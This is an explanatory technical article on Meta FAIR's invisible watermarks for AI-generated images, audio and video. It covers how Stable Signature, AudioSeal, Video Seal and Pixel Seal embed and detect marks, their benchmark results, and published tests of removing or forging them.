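# Meta FAIR's invisible watermarks for AI-generated images, audio and video

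## What is an invisible watermark, and how does Stable Signature build one into an image generator?

People often cannot tell AI-generated images, speech and video from real photographs and recordings. In one experiment that Fernandez cites in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), participants sorted real faces from AI-generated ones with 48.2% accuracy, slightly worse than guessing. A file's metadata can record its origin, but it tends to disappear when someone takes a screenshot or uploads the file again. An invisible watermark puts this information in the image, recording or video itself, as a signal that people do not notice and software can read.

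The word "watermark" comes from papermaking. From the thirteenth century, Italian papermakers used wire moulds that left a mark in the sheet, visible when held up to the light. Digital watermarking began in the early 1990s as a defence against copying. Film studios, for example, hide a different mark in each copy they distribute so that they can trace a leaked copy to its recipient. Interest revived around 2020 with generative models, whose providers can mark the output before anyone else receives it.

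Much of the recent open work comes from FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory. Pierre Fernandez, Guillaume Couairon, Hervé Jégou, Matthijs Douze and Teddy Furon developed Stable Signature, FAIR's watermark for image generators, with the French research institute Inria. They posted the paper in March 2023, and Meta announced the method and its code that October. AudioSeal for speech and Video Seal for video followed in 2024, and Pixel Seal for images and video followed in December 2025.

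### Watermarks and passive detection

The main alternative to watermarking is passive detection, which guesses whether AI made a file from traces such as odd frequencies in an image or the artifacts of a voice synthesizer. In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) objected to its error rate. The best passive detector they knew of found half of the generated images while wrongly flagging about 1 real image in 100. On a platform that receives a billion images a day, that would mean about 10 million false alarms daily.

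Passive detectors have improved since, at least on test collections. The FOX detector, from *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), reaches a mean AUC of 96.1 over 33 generators and 93.4 over the 14 newest. AUC is the chance, in percent, that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random real image, so guessing would score 50.

Passive detectors do much worse on fakes that have circulated online. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gathered 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images from news outlets, fact-checking sites and social posts, along with 638 genuine photographs. Ten specialised visual detectors found 27.6% of the fakes on average and wrongly flagged 11.6% of the photographs. The most accurate general-purpose model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, found 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the photographs. The test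 did not include FOX. A false alarm rate above 1% is still far too high for automatic decisions on a large platform. Passive detection has the clear advantage of working on files whose makers never added a mark.

### Payload, bit accuracy and the detection test

Most current watermarks for images and audio use two neural networks. The embedder takes an image and a string of bits, called the payload, and returns a slightly altered image. The extractor takes an image, which someone may have cropped or compressed, and predicts the bits. Bit accuracy is the share of payload bits predicted correctly, and random guessing gives about 0.5. Designers have to balance payload size, robustness to editing and invisibility, because a stronger signal survives more editing and can carry more bits but is easier to see.

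An extractor returns some string of bits for every image, marked or not, so the provider needs a rule for deciding when a match is too good to be luck. Stable Signature's payload is 48 bits. The provider compares the extracted bits with its own signature and counts the matches, M. On an unmarked image each bit should agree with the signature half the time, like a coin toss. M then follows a binomial distribution with an average of 24, and the chance of at least τ matches is

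P(M ≥ τ) = [C(48, τ) + C(48, τ+1) + … + C(48, 48)] / 2⁴⁸

where C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of 48. Forty or more matches occur by chance about 1.7 times in a million, and 41 or more about 3 times in 10 million. Suppose the provider wants a false positive rate (the share of unmarked files wrongly flagged as marked) of at most one in a million. The threshold must then be 41. Up to seven bits can be wrong and the image still counts as marked.

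The same test can identify who made an image, if each user's copy of the generator writes a different signature. The software then compares the extracted bits with N signatures, and every comparison is another opportunity for a lucky match. If p is the false positive rate of a single comparison, the overall rate is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, or roughly N × p. With 1,000 users, p has to fall to one in a billion to keep the overall rate at one in a million, and the threshold rises to 44. The formula gives the following values:

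| Matches required (of 48) | Chance that an unmarked image passes one comparison | Most users at an overall false positive rate of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 in 600,000 | none |
| 41 | 1 in 3.2 million | 3 |
| 44 | 1 in 1.3 billion | about 1,300 |
| 46 | 1 in 240 billion | about 240,000 |
| 48 | 1 in 280 trillion | about 280 million |

More users therefore mean less tolerance for damaged bits.

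### Post-hoc and in-model watermarks

A post-hoc watermark is added to a file after the generator has finished it. For an in-model watermark, developers change the generator's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that its output carries the mark. Generation-time methods leave the weights alone and alter the generation process, for instance by changing the random noise from which an image generator starts. Meta's current catalogue lists Stable Signature with the in-model and generation-time methods.

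The difference between post-hoc and in-model watermarks matters most when a company publishes its generator. The original open release of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, added its watermark post hoc, and anyone could switch it off by disabling a single line of the source code. An in-model watermark can't be switched off this way, because the network that generates the image also embeds the watermark. *Stable Signature* (2023), Meta's announcement of the method, reported that people had already made more than 11 billion images with models from three open-source repositories.

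A company that runs its generator on its own servers has less reason to worry, because users cannot reach the code. Post-hoc marking is then attractive because it works with any generator and the payload can change from file to file. In a later FAIR paper, *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026) call it the industry's method of choice because of this flexibility.

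### How Stable Signature works

Stable Signature applies to latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion. These models start with random noise in a compressed representation of images, called the latent space, and remove the noise step by step, guided by a text prompt. A separate network, the decoder, then turns the result into pixels.

Stable Signature changes only the decoder. In the first phase, which doesn't involve the generator, Fernandez and colleagues train an embedder and an extractor together, following a 2018 design called HiDDeN. For each training image x, the embedder receives a random 48-bit message and produces a pattern δ. The marked image is x + αδ, where α = 0.3 sets the strength. To imitate what happens to pictures online, software then either crops the marked image, resizes it or leaves it unchanged, and half the time also compresses it as a JPEG. The extractor tries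 to read the message from the result. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the message loss, a cross-entropy that grows as the extractor's reading departs from the true bits. This phase takes about a day on eight GPUs.

The extractor must be trained on simulated edits to read the message after some kinds of damage. In a smaller trial with 16-bit messages, an extractor trained without these edits had a bit accuracy of 0.50 after strong JPEG compression and 0.48 after resizing, no better than chance. Training with the edits raised these figures to 0.90 and 0.91. After cropping, bit accuracy was 1.00 with or without that training.

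The researchers then discard the embedder. They needed it only to train the extractor, so they made little effort to keep its marks invisible.

The binomial test assumes that the bits extracted from an unmarked image behave like independent, fair coin tosses. The extractor's raw bits did not, and one of them came out as 1 about 95% of the time. The researchers therefore add a final layer that subtracts the average output and removes the correlations between bits, which is called whitening. According to the supplement to *The Stable Signature*, the most lopsided bit then averaged 0.68, against 0.52 in a simulation of fair coins. Because the bits were still imperfect, the researchers checked the formula on 1.4 million unmarked photographs from ImageNet, using ten random signatures. The observed false positive rate matched the prediction almost exactly, though the formula slightly overestimated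 rates below one in a million. The check covers rates down to about one in 10 million, and estimates of rarer false positives rely on the formula alone.

In the second phase the provider chooses one fixed signature and fine-tunes the decoder to write it. A training image passes through the generator's own encoder, which yields a latent. Two decoders turn that latent back into pixels: the original, which stays as it was, and the copy in training. The extractor, now frozen, reads the copy's picture. Fine-tuning minimises

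L = L_m + λ L_i

Here L_m is the message loss, measured against the fixed signature. L_i is a perceptual loss, which estimates how different the two decoders' pictures look to a person, and λ, normally 0.2, is its weight. The process takes 100 iterations with four images each, about a minute on one GPU. It includes no simulated edits, but the decoder still learns to write marks that survive editing because the extractor already responds to such marks.

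From then on, every image the generator makes carries the signature, with no extra computing time per image. The diffusion process is unchanged, so the same decoder also works for editing images, filling in missing parts and increasing resolution. Meta adds that the signature survives common ways of customising a model, such as DreamBooth, which teaches a generator to draw a particular person or pet. These methods change the latent model but not the decoder.

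### What the 2023 tests found

The researchers tested the method on an existing generator with 2.2 billion parameters, trained on an internal collection of 330 million licensed image-text pairs. To test detection, they fine-tuned the decoder with ten random signatures and generated 1,000 images for each, using captions from a standard photo collection. At a false positive rate of one in a billion, the test detected 99% of unedited images, 84% of images cropped to 10% of the picture, and 65% of images that were cropped to half, brightened and JPEG-compressed.

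Bit accuracy helps explain the drop. A false-alarm rate of one in a billion requires at least 44 of the 48 bits to match. After the combined edits, bit accuracy averaged 0.92, or about 44 bits, so a typical image was right at the threshold. Stronger JPEG compression alone, at quality 50, lowered it to 0.88, or about 42 bits. A provider can detect some of the missed images by accepting more false alarms. At a rate of one in a million, the test caught about 90% of the images after the 10% crop. All these figures are for ordinary edits, and stronger methods are available to someone deliberately trying to remove the watermark.

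To test identification, Fernandez and colleagues fine-tuned 1,000 decoders, each with its own signature, and generated 100 images with each. They simulated a larger population by adding signatures that belonged to no decoder. Among 100,000 users, the test identified the right one for 98% of unedited images and for 40% after the combined edits, and it never identified the wrong one. The researchers argue that even 40% may deter misuse, because a user who makes three images would be identified about 80% of the time (1 − 0.6³ = 0.78). That calculation assumes the three misses are independent, but they may not be if someone keeps producing the same kind of picture, since some pictures retain the watermark poorly.

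The decoder learned to put the signal in textured areas, where the eye is less sensitive to changes, and to leave plain backgrounds intact. This hides the watermark well, but it makes very uniform images hard to mark, and the extractor can't read the watermark from a crop of blue sky.

The watermark's measured effect on image quality depends on the metric. FID, which compares a set of generated images with real ones (lower is better), was 19.6, marginally better than without the watermark. PSNR, which compares each marked image with its unmarked version pixel by pixel, was about 30 decibels, equivalent to a typical error of 3% of the brightness range. The researchers concede that this PSNR is "a bit low" for a watermark, but argue that the image only has to look natural because nobody outside the laboratory sees the unmarked version. A provider can change the balance between image quality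 and bit accuracy by adjusting the weight λ. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.025 raised bit accuracy after combined edits from 0.85 to 0.95, but reduced PSNR from 31.4 to 24.6 decibels.

The researchers also ran four post-hoc methods on generated images, again with 48-bit payloads. DCT-DWT is the method from the original Stable Diffusion release.

| Method | PSNR (dB) | Bit accuracy, unedited | Crop to 10% | Combined edits | Extra seconds per image |
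|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCT-DWT | 39.5 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| SSL Watermark | 31.1 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| FNNS | 32.1 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| HiDDeN | 32.0 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| Stable Signature | 30.0 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.00 |

Stable Signature was clearly more robust than the mark that Stable Diffusion shipped with, which was unreadable after either edit. HiDDeN, applied after generation, was at least as robust as Stable Signature and stayed closer to the original image. The researchers reply that HiDDeN's bits are not independent without whitening, so its false positive rate has no comparable guarantee, and that the post-hoc methods tended to leave visible artifacts. On these numbers, the argument for Stable Signature in 2023 was that it adds no computation to image generation and can't be removed by simply deleting a line of published code.

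### Limits of the design, and a successor

Each decoder writes only one signature. *METR* (2024), a paper on a rival watermark, calls this "not feasible" for services with millions of users, where the message is often a user ID. Storing a million decoders and loading the right one for every request seems harder than fine-tuning them. At a minute each, the fine-tuning would take a single GPU a little under two years, or a few hundred GPUs a couple of days. The design suits a provider that distributes a limited number of model copies better than it suits a mass-market service.

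The method also requires a latent decoder that can be retrained, so it does not work with generators that have no latent space. Meta acknowledged this limitation in 2023 and said the method might therefore not be "future proof".

DistSeal, the method of Rebuffi and colleagues, still needs a latent space but does not have to build the watermark into the decoder. Its embedder marks latents instead of pixels, and developers can then train either the decoder or the generating network to reproduce the marked result. This also works for autoregressive image generators, which build a picture as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model builds text. With the watermark in the generating network, bit accuracy averaged 94.8% across a range of edits for a diffusion model and 89.1% for an autoregressive one.

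The same paper compares the two training methods using the same extractor, the same decoder and 64-bit payloads. Stable Signature discards the embedder and trains the decoder to produce a pattern from which the extractor can recover the message. DistSeal keeps the embedder and trains the decoder to copy images the embedder has already marked. After combined edits, Stable Signature's method reached a bit accuracy of 77.7% at best and DistSeal's 91.3%.

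## How do AudioSeal, Video Seal and Pixel Seal work?

AudioSeal, Video Seal and Pixel Seal are all post-hoc methods, which add a watermark to finished files. As in the first phase of Stable Signature, the researchers train an embedder and an extractor together, applying simulated edits to the embedder's output before it reaches the extractor.

### AudioSeal: finding the marked part of a recording

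San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) designed AudioSeal to show which parts of a recording carry the watermark, because someone can insert a few seconds of cloned speech into a genuine recording. Changing one word may reverse the meaning of a sentence. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* calls AudioSeal's embedder a generator and its extractor a detector.

The strongest earlier method, WavMark, hides 32 bits in each second of audio. Ten of them form a fixed pattern that shows where a message begins. To find it, software checks one-second windows, moving forward 0.05 seconds at a time. If a recording is unmarked, the software has to check every window, which takes a lot of computation on a social media platform, where most recordings are unmarked. WavMark's false positives are also hard to predict. On 10,000 genuine clips, its raw outputs centred on about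 0.38 instead of 0.5, so the extracted bits were 0 more often than 1 and the binomial formula would greatly underestimate the false positive rate.

AudioSeal detects the watermark separately from reading its payload. Its embedder takes a speech waveform s and produces a second waveform δ of the same length, and the marked recording is s + δ. AudioSeal works with audio that has 16,000 values, or samples, per second. The extractor estimates the probability that the watermark is present at each sample. Software flags the recording if the average probability exceeds a threshold, normally 0.5, and the individual probabilities show where the marked speech starts and stops without a pattern search.

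To teach the extractor this precision, the researchers remove the watermark from random parts of the training clips. Software picks five 0.1-second stretches in each one-second clip. For each stretch, it restores the original audio with probability 0.4, substitutes silence or another recording with probability 0.2 each, and otherwise changes nothing. It then applies an edit such as a filter, noise or a change of speed, with a higher probability for edits that the extractor handles badly. The extractor has to label every sample as marked or unmarked, and the loss averages its errors over all samples.

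To hide the watermark, AudioSeal relies on auditory masking: people struggle to hear a quiet sound when a louder one occupies the same frequencies at the same moment. San Roman and colleagues divide the speech and the watermark into frequency bands b and short time windows w, and compare their loudness in each:

l(b,w) = Loudness(δ) − Loudness(s)

L_loud = Σ softmax(l)(b,w) × l(b,w)

The softmax function gives the most weight to the places where the watermark is loudest relative to the speech, so training quietens it there and changes it little where it is already inaudible. As a result, the watermark follows the shape of the speech. Relative to the speech, it has about 17 times the power of WavMark's, but listeners did not find it more disturbing. At least 20 people rated each of 100 clips on a scale from 0 to 100. AudioSeal averaged 77.1, WavMark 71.5 and the original recordings 80.5. The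 reported margins of error, about 6 and 7 points, are too wide to establish that AudioSeal sounds better than WavMark.

A provider can add a 16-bit message to identify the version of the model that made a recording. The extractor then outputs 16 further values per sample. Software averages each value over the marked samples to decode the message, then picks the known message that differs from it in the fewest bits.

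### How AudioSeal compared with WavMark

The researchers tested both methods under 15 conditions, including one with no edit. Each test used 10,000 marked and 10,000 unmarked ten-second clips. Most of the edits were harsher than those used to train AudioSeal. The table gives the AUC for some of the conditions, where random guessing would score 0.5.

| Condition | AudioSeal | WavMark |
|---|---|---|
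| No edit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MP3 compression | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| EnCodec (compression by a neural network) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Speed raised by 25% | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| White noise | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Low-pass filter (removes high frequencies) | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| High-pass filter (removes low frequencies) | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Average of all 15 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

AudioSeal is clearly vulnerable to high-pass filters. Its detection accuracy fell to 0.61 when a filter removed everything below 1,500 hertz, and even the best threshold wrongly flagged 60% of the unmarked clips. This happens because the loudness loss pushes the watermark towards the frequencies where speech is strongest, which are mostly low. WavMark uses high frequencies and is vulnerable to low-pass filters instead. San Roman and colleagues argue that low frequencies are the better choice, since a high-pass filter at 1,500 hertz damages speech much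 more than a low-pass filter at the same frequency. That is a fair defence for speech, but for generated music and sound effects, accuracy after the high-pass filter was 0.52, barely better than guessing.

The accuracy figures somewhat overstate how well both methods would work on a platform, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy for each edit. A platform has to choose one threshold without knowing how a recording has been edited.

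AudioSeal's developers tested localisation by marking only part of each ten-second clip and measuring the overlap between the marked segment and the one the software detected. The overlap is the time the two segments share divided by the total time they cover. With one second marked, they report an overlap of 0.99 for AudioSeal and 0.35 for WavMark. An appendix to their paper gives 0.80 for AudioSeal in what it describes as the same test. Both figures are far above WavMark's, but the claim of near-perfect localisation depends on the higher one.

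AudioSeal is also much faster than WavMark. On one GPU, its extractor took about 3 milliseconds per clip, whether or not the clip carried a watermark. WavMark took 106 milliseconds on marked clips and 1,711 on unmarked ones, so AudioSeal was 485 times as fast on unmarked clips, which are more common. AudioSeal also added watermarks 14 times as fast as WavMark.

Identifying the source is harder than detecting the mark. With 10,000 possible model versions, AudioSeal attributed 11.84% of the clips it detected to the wrong one, against 4.02% for WavMark. But it detected more clips, so it still attributed slightly more of the total correctly, 56.4% against 54.4%. These figures are averages over the edits. The short message probably explains many of the errors. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 messages, so if 10,000 random ones are in use, each differs from two or three others, on average, by a single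 bit, and one misread bit can point to the wrong version.

*Watermark Anything with Localized Messages* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) brought localisation to images. Its model, WAM, finds the watermarked areas of an image and can read separate 32-bit messages from areas no larger than 10% of the image.

### Video Seal: surviving compression at a reasonable cost

A provider could watermark a video by applying an image watermark to each frame, but this would take a lot of computation. A 14-second clip at 24 frames per second has 336 frames, each of which may contain millions of pixels. The watermark also may not survive compression. Platforms usually recompress uploads with a codec such as H.264, which stores some frames in full and reconstructs the others from what changes between them. To save space, the codec discards detail that viewers are unlikely to miss, and an invisible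 watermark consists of such detail.

Fernandez, Elsahar and colleagues (2024), in *Video Seal*, use fairly small networks, with 16 million parameters in the embedder and 24 million in the extractor. The payload is 96 bits. To mark a frame x, software shrinks it to 256 by 256 pixels, and the embedder computes a watermark w at that size. Software then enlarges the watermark and adds it to the original frame:

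x_w = x + α × resize(w)

The number α sets the watermark's strength. The embedder does the same amount of computation for a small video as for a 4K one, though resizing and adding the watermark take longer on large frames.

The embedder processes only every fourth frame, and software copies the resulting watermark to the next three. Leaving those three frames unmarked would take the embedder the same amount of computation, but would dilute the signal. When things move quickly, though, a copied watermark may no longer fit the frame and can appear as a faint shadow.

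The extractor processes each frame separately and gives a score for every bit. Software averages these scores across the frames, then sets each bit to 0 or 1. Using more frames improves accuracy because errors in single frames partly cancel out. Giving more weight to frames with stronger scores raised bit accuracy after combined edits only slightly, from 0.730 to 0.742 at best.

Training a watermark to survive H.264 is difficult because neural networks learn by tracing an error backwards through each step of a calculation, and this does not work for some of a codec's steps, such as rounding. Some earlier researchers trained a second network to imitate the codec. Fernandez and colleagues use the real codec with a shortcut called a straight-through estimator. The extractor trains on frames that H.264 has actually compressed, so it learns from real compression damage. When the error is traced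 back to the embedder, the calculation treats the compression as if it had changed nothing, so the direction of each correction is only approximate.

The researchers first train on still images, then on a mix of images and short clips. In a smaller trial with 16 bits, training on video from the start largely failed. Near the end of training, they freeze the embedder and train only the extractor, which improves how well it reads the watermark without making the watermark more visible.

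### Video Seal's results

Fernandez and colleagues reported that no trained video watermark was publicly available for comparison, so they adapted image watermarks with the same resizing and frame-copying methods. The combined test compressed each video with H.264, cropped it to half its area and halved its brightness. Video Seal's bit accuracy averaged 0.73, against 0.55 for WAM, the only other Meta model in the test. HiDDeN, the 2018 design, reached 0.61 after the researchers retrained it with the same edits.

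The average covers three levels of compression, and Video Seal's bit accuracy fell from 0.89 at the mildest to 0.72 at the middle level and 0.58 at the strongest. Its advantage also depends on the combination of edits. Against compression alone it averaged 0.85, slightly below three of the image watermarks, including WAM at 0.86. Two of the image methods failed when the picture was cropped or rotated, because their designers had trained them only on edits that leave every pixel in its place.

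### Why the payload size matters

Bit accuracies are hard to compare when the payloads differ, because the longer the payload, the less likely a guess is to stray far from 0.5. The binomial test described earlier gives the chance that an unmarked file matches a given share of the bits:

| Payload | Bits matched | Chance for an unmarked file | Matches needed for a false positive rate of one in a million |
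|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 23 (72%) | 1 in 100 | 30 (94%) |
| 96 bits | 70 (73%) | 4.0 in a million | 72 (75%) |
| 256 bits | 187 (73%) | 4.7 in 10¹⁴ | 167 (65%) |

At a limit of one false alarm in a million, a video with 73% of its 96 bits intact would narrowly fail the test, while the same accuracy with 256 bits would pass easily. Fernandez and colleagues therefore report the probability alongside bit accuracy. They use it to compare methods, not as a measured false positive rate.

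A later version, Video Seal 1.0, carries 256 bits, as does Pixel Seal. *We Can Hide More Bits* (Petrov, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) presents ChunkySeal, an image model that carries 1,024 bits, and calculates that the theoretical limit is orders of magnitude above what current models achieve.

### Pixel Seal: making the watermark harder to see

Video Seal's watermark had a PSNR of 48 decibels on video, the highest in the comparison and a level that usually indicates a nearly invisible watermark. The researchers still warned that its artifacts could be "annoying to the human eye", depending on the video. PSNR averages the error over all pixels, so a few visible blobs in a clear sky hardly affect it. Training a network on this kind of error therefore does little to remove them.

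*Pixel Seal* (Souček, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) drops such losses and trains the model on the message loss and an adversarial loss. The adversarial loss comes from a third network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish marked images from originals while the embedder learns to fool it. To make the watermark fainter, developers can exaggerate it in the images given to the discriminator, so that the discriminator detects smaller flaws.

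The discriminator checks whether an image looks natural, but a natural-looking image may not stay close to the original. That matters little for AI-generated pictures, but a photographer would object to changes in a photograph. Pixel Seal therefore also multiplies the watermark by a map of where changes are harder to see. The map's values are high along edges and in texture, and low in flat areas.

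Training can easily collapse, because the surest way to fool the discriminator is to add no watermark at all. Souček and colleagues avoid this with three stages:

1. The embedder and extractor train on the message loss alone, with the watermark at full strength (α = 1.0) and plainly visible.
2. Once bit accuracy stops improving, the adversarial loss joins in and α falls gradually to 0.2.
3. Training continues at the final strength, if necessary with other images or edits to suit a particular use.

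Bit accuracy stayed at 0.50 when the researchers started at the final strength or used the adversarial loss from the beginning. It also stayed there when they added a conventional pixel-error loss at full weight. At a tenth of that weight, the pixel-error loss made little difference to robustness or visibility. Adversarial-only training is therefore useful mainly because it removes a loss weight that is easy to get wrong.

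High-resolution training contributed more to robustness. Like Video Seal, Pixel Seal computes its watermark at 256 by 256 pixels and then enlarges it to fit the image. Earlier models were trained entirely at the small size, so their extractors had no training on enlarged watermarks. Souček and colleagues include the enlargement in training and apply the edits, the discriminator and the visibility map at the image's full size, though they limit training images to 768 pixels a side for practical reasons. On photographs, this raised bit accuracy after combined edits from 0.68 to 0.94.

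Pixel Seal's developers did not train it on video, but they use temporal pooling to watermark videos efficiently. This method averages the features of four neighbouring frames midway through the embedder, where the features describe the general content of the scene and differ little between frames. The last layers still compute a separate watermark for each frame, which avoids the shadows that copying one watermark across frames can cause. Averaging at the deepest of three positions in the embedder did not speed up embedding, but averaging at the two shallower ones made it 1.7 and 2.2 times as fast as processing every frame in full. Bit accuracy hardly changed.

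### Pixel Seal's results, and the hard case

The image test used 1,000 pictures generated by Meta AI, the company's assistant. Geometric edits include cropping and rotation. Combined edits include cropping, JPEG compression and a change in brightness, with H.264 compression instead of JPEG for video. The generated videos come from Meta's Movie Gen. Video Seal 0.0 is the 96-bit model from 2024, and InvisMark is a rival image watermark.

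| Bit accuracy | Payload | Images, geometric | Images, combined | Generated video, combined | Filmed video, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Seal | 256 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Video Seal 1.0 | 256 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Video Seal 0.0 | 96 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| WAM | 32 | 0.77 | 0.62 | not tested | not tested |
| InvisMark | 94 | 0.77 | 0.94 | not tested | not tested |

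These figures are not directly comparable with those in the *Video Seal* paper, because the tests used different edits. The 96-bit Video Seal model averaged 0.73 on filmed video in that paper and 0.64 here.

Pixel Seal is clearly better than Meta's earlier models on images. InvisMark recovered a larger share of its bits after combined edits, but it carries far fewer, so Pixel Seal's result is still the stronger evidence of a watermark. The researchers estimated visibility with a model trained on Meta's internal user studies, where a score of 1 means that 75% of observers would notice the difference. Pixel Seal scored 0.34, which makes it less visible than Video Seal 0.0 (1.07) but more visible than InvisMark (0.26). The lowest score, 0.19, went to a version of TrustMark that was unreadable after combined edits.

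Video compression together with other edits remains the hard case. On filmed video, Pixel Seal's bit accuracy was 0.98 after geometric edits and 0.86 after compression, but 0.68 after both together with a change in brightness. On generated video, Pixel Seal merely equalled the bit accuracy of the 2024 model, though with a much larger payload. An accuracy of 0.70 over 256 bits is ample for detecting a watermark. For reading a message it is a severe loss. The *Video Seal* paper includes a standard formula for how much information survives when a share p of n bits is wrong:

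C = n × [1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

With n = 256 and p = 0.3, C is about 30 bits. A provider who wanted to recover an identifier from such a video could hide at most about 30 bits of information and would have to use the rest of the payload for error correction.

So far in 2026, FAIR's work has focused more on speed than on this problem. DistSeal, the January 2026 method that marks an image generator's latents, can also work post hoc, with a new payload for each image. Rebuffi and colleagues report that it is up to 20 times as fast as a comparable pixel watermark, but less robust. On images from a diffusion model, its bit accuracy after combined edits was 84.3%, against 97.3% for the pixel version.

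## Can the watermarks be removed or forged, and what does open release change?

Cropping and compression damage a watermark by accident, but an attacker removes or forges one on purpose. For example, an attacker might remove the watermark from an AI-generated recording so that it passes as genuine, or add a forged watermark to a real photograph to discredit it as an AI fake. How hard this is depends mostly on whether the attacker has a few marked files, access to a detection service, or the extractor itself.

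### Ordinary edits in an independent benchmark

*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) compared 12 watermarking methods on 85 images, 46 audio clips and six short videos, using 32 routine edits. The researchers work for a company that makes provenance software but developed none of the methods. They ranked only models whose licences allow commercial use, and placed Pixel Seal first for images and video and AudioSeal first for audio, based on quality, robustness, speed and cost.

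The table shows their results for images after JPEG compression at quality 75, a common setting. Detection uses the binomial test, with a limit of one false positive in a million.

| Image watermark | Payload (bits) | Bit accuracy | Images that pass the detection test | Images with every bit correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Seal, default strength | 256 | 0.998 | 100% | 76.5% |
| Pixel Seal, three-quarters strength | 256 | 0.988 | 100% | 31.8% |
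| Video Seal 1.0 | 256 | 0.997 | 100% | 65.9% |
| WAM | 32 | 0.994 | 97.6% | 91.8% |
| ChunkySeal | 1,024 | 0.934 | 94.1% | 3.5% |
| TrustMark-Q | 100 | 0.999 | 100% | 100% |

Pixel Seal is reliable for checking whether an image carries a known payload, but less so for reading an unknown one. TrustMark-Q recovers its message every time because it uses 35 of its 100 bits for error correction, which Meta's models lack. The methods differ more clearly under cropping. On images cropped to half their width and height, Video Seal's bit accuracy fell to 0.50, no better than guessing. Pixel Seal at three-quarters strength scored 0.83, still more than enough for detection, and WAM scored 0.96.

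On video, Pixel Seal and Video Seal both had a bit accuracy of about 0.98 after ordinary H.264 compression at their default strength. Pixel Seal's accuracy was far lower, at 0.68, on filmed video in Meta's own combined test, which added cropping and a change in brightness. Doubling Pixel Seal's strength raised its bit accuracy to 0.999 but lowered PSNR from 46 to 40 decibels. More strength does not always help, since Video Seal's bit accuracy was lower at 5.5 times the default strength than at twice the default. These results are a rough guide because they come from only six clips of 2.5 seconds each.

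AudioSeal's bit accuracy was 0.997 after MP3 compression. A second experiment, mostly on music, used 20 harsher edits, including short excerpts, loud background music and changes of speed. AudioSeal recovered all 16 bits from only 24% of the edited copies, and from none whose pitch, tempo or speed had changed. San Roman and colleagues had reported near-perfect results for sped-up speech, but only for detecting the watermark, not for recovering its bits. Chromaprint, which needs no watermark because it compares recordings with a registry, identified 67% of the same copies. At least one of the two methods succeeded on 71%. In a similar experiment on video, Video Seal passed its detection test on 92% of copies, and adding registry methods barely raised that figure.

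The benchmark also checked for false positives. Across 17,000 comparisons between unmarked images and unrelated payloads, Pixel Seal's extractor never matched more than 158 of 256 bits, below the 167 required for detection. This fits the binomial formula, but 85 images are too few to confirm a rate of one in a million directly. AudioSeal's 16-bit message is too short for such a test, because even a perfect match happens by chance once in 65,536 tries. Software has to rely on AudioSeal's separate detection output, which wrongly flagged 1 of 8,400 edited copies of unmarked recordings. A single false positive is too little data to estimate the true rate well, and a large platform would need a rate much lower than 1 in 8,400.

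### Removing Stable Signature

Fernandez and colleagues tested deliberate removal on 5,000 generated images. An attacker with no inside knowledge could bring bit accuracy close to 0.5 only by visibly degrading the image, to a PSNR below 26 decibels. Evading detection is somewhat easier than this result suggests, because detection requires 41 of 48 bits to match, so an image escapes once its bit accuracy falls below about 0.85.

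An attacker with the generator's original autoencoder (its encoder and unmarked decoder) erased the watermark at a PSNR above 29 decibels. This is a very small loss of quality, since the watermark alone puts an image about 30 decibels from its unmarked version. Fernandez and colleagues consider access to the original autoencoder a strong assumption, because a provider need not distribute the original generator. However, their test generator used an autoencoder that open-source models also use. If a provider builds on a public autoencoder, attackers have this access even if the provider releases nothing.

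Attackers with access to the extractor could remove the watermark with less distortion than attackers without it. They could also write another user's signature into an unmarked image to frame that user. The researchers therefore stress that the provider should keep the extractor private.

Someone who has the generator can attack the model instead of its images. Fernandez and colleagues tried retraining the generator to remove the watermark, but found it difficult to lower bit accuracy much without causing artifacts. In *Stable Signature is Unstable* (2024), Hu, Jiang and colleagues later removed the watermark from a published generator while largely preserving image quality.

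Users can also combine their copies of the model. When Fernandez and colleagues tested this with two users, the extractor still read the bits on which the two signatures agreed, but the other bits came out at random. Two random 48-bit signatures agree on about 24 bits, and about half of the other 24 will match each user's signature by chance. The combined model's images therefore match each user on about 36 bits, usually too few to be flagged. The researchers suggest designing the signatures with codes from traitor tracing, the study of how to identify people who collude in this way.

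### Removing AudioSeal and Video Seal

For AudioSeal, San Roman and colleagues compared three attackers on 1,000 five-second clips. They measured the damage with PESQ, an automatic speech-quality score, and regarded anything below 4 as strongly degraded.

- The first attacker had the detector itself, and raised the detection error by around 80% while keeping PESQ above 4.
- The second lacked the weights but could train new networks with the same design and data.
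- The third knew nothing about the method and had only a service that produced marked speech, plus ordinary recordings.

The second and third attackers did better than random noise, but they still had to degrade the sound significantly to raise the detection error by 50%. The experiment tested only removal, not how easily someone could forge AudioSeal's watermark.

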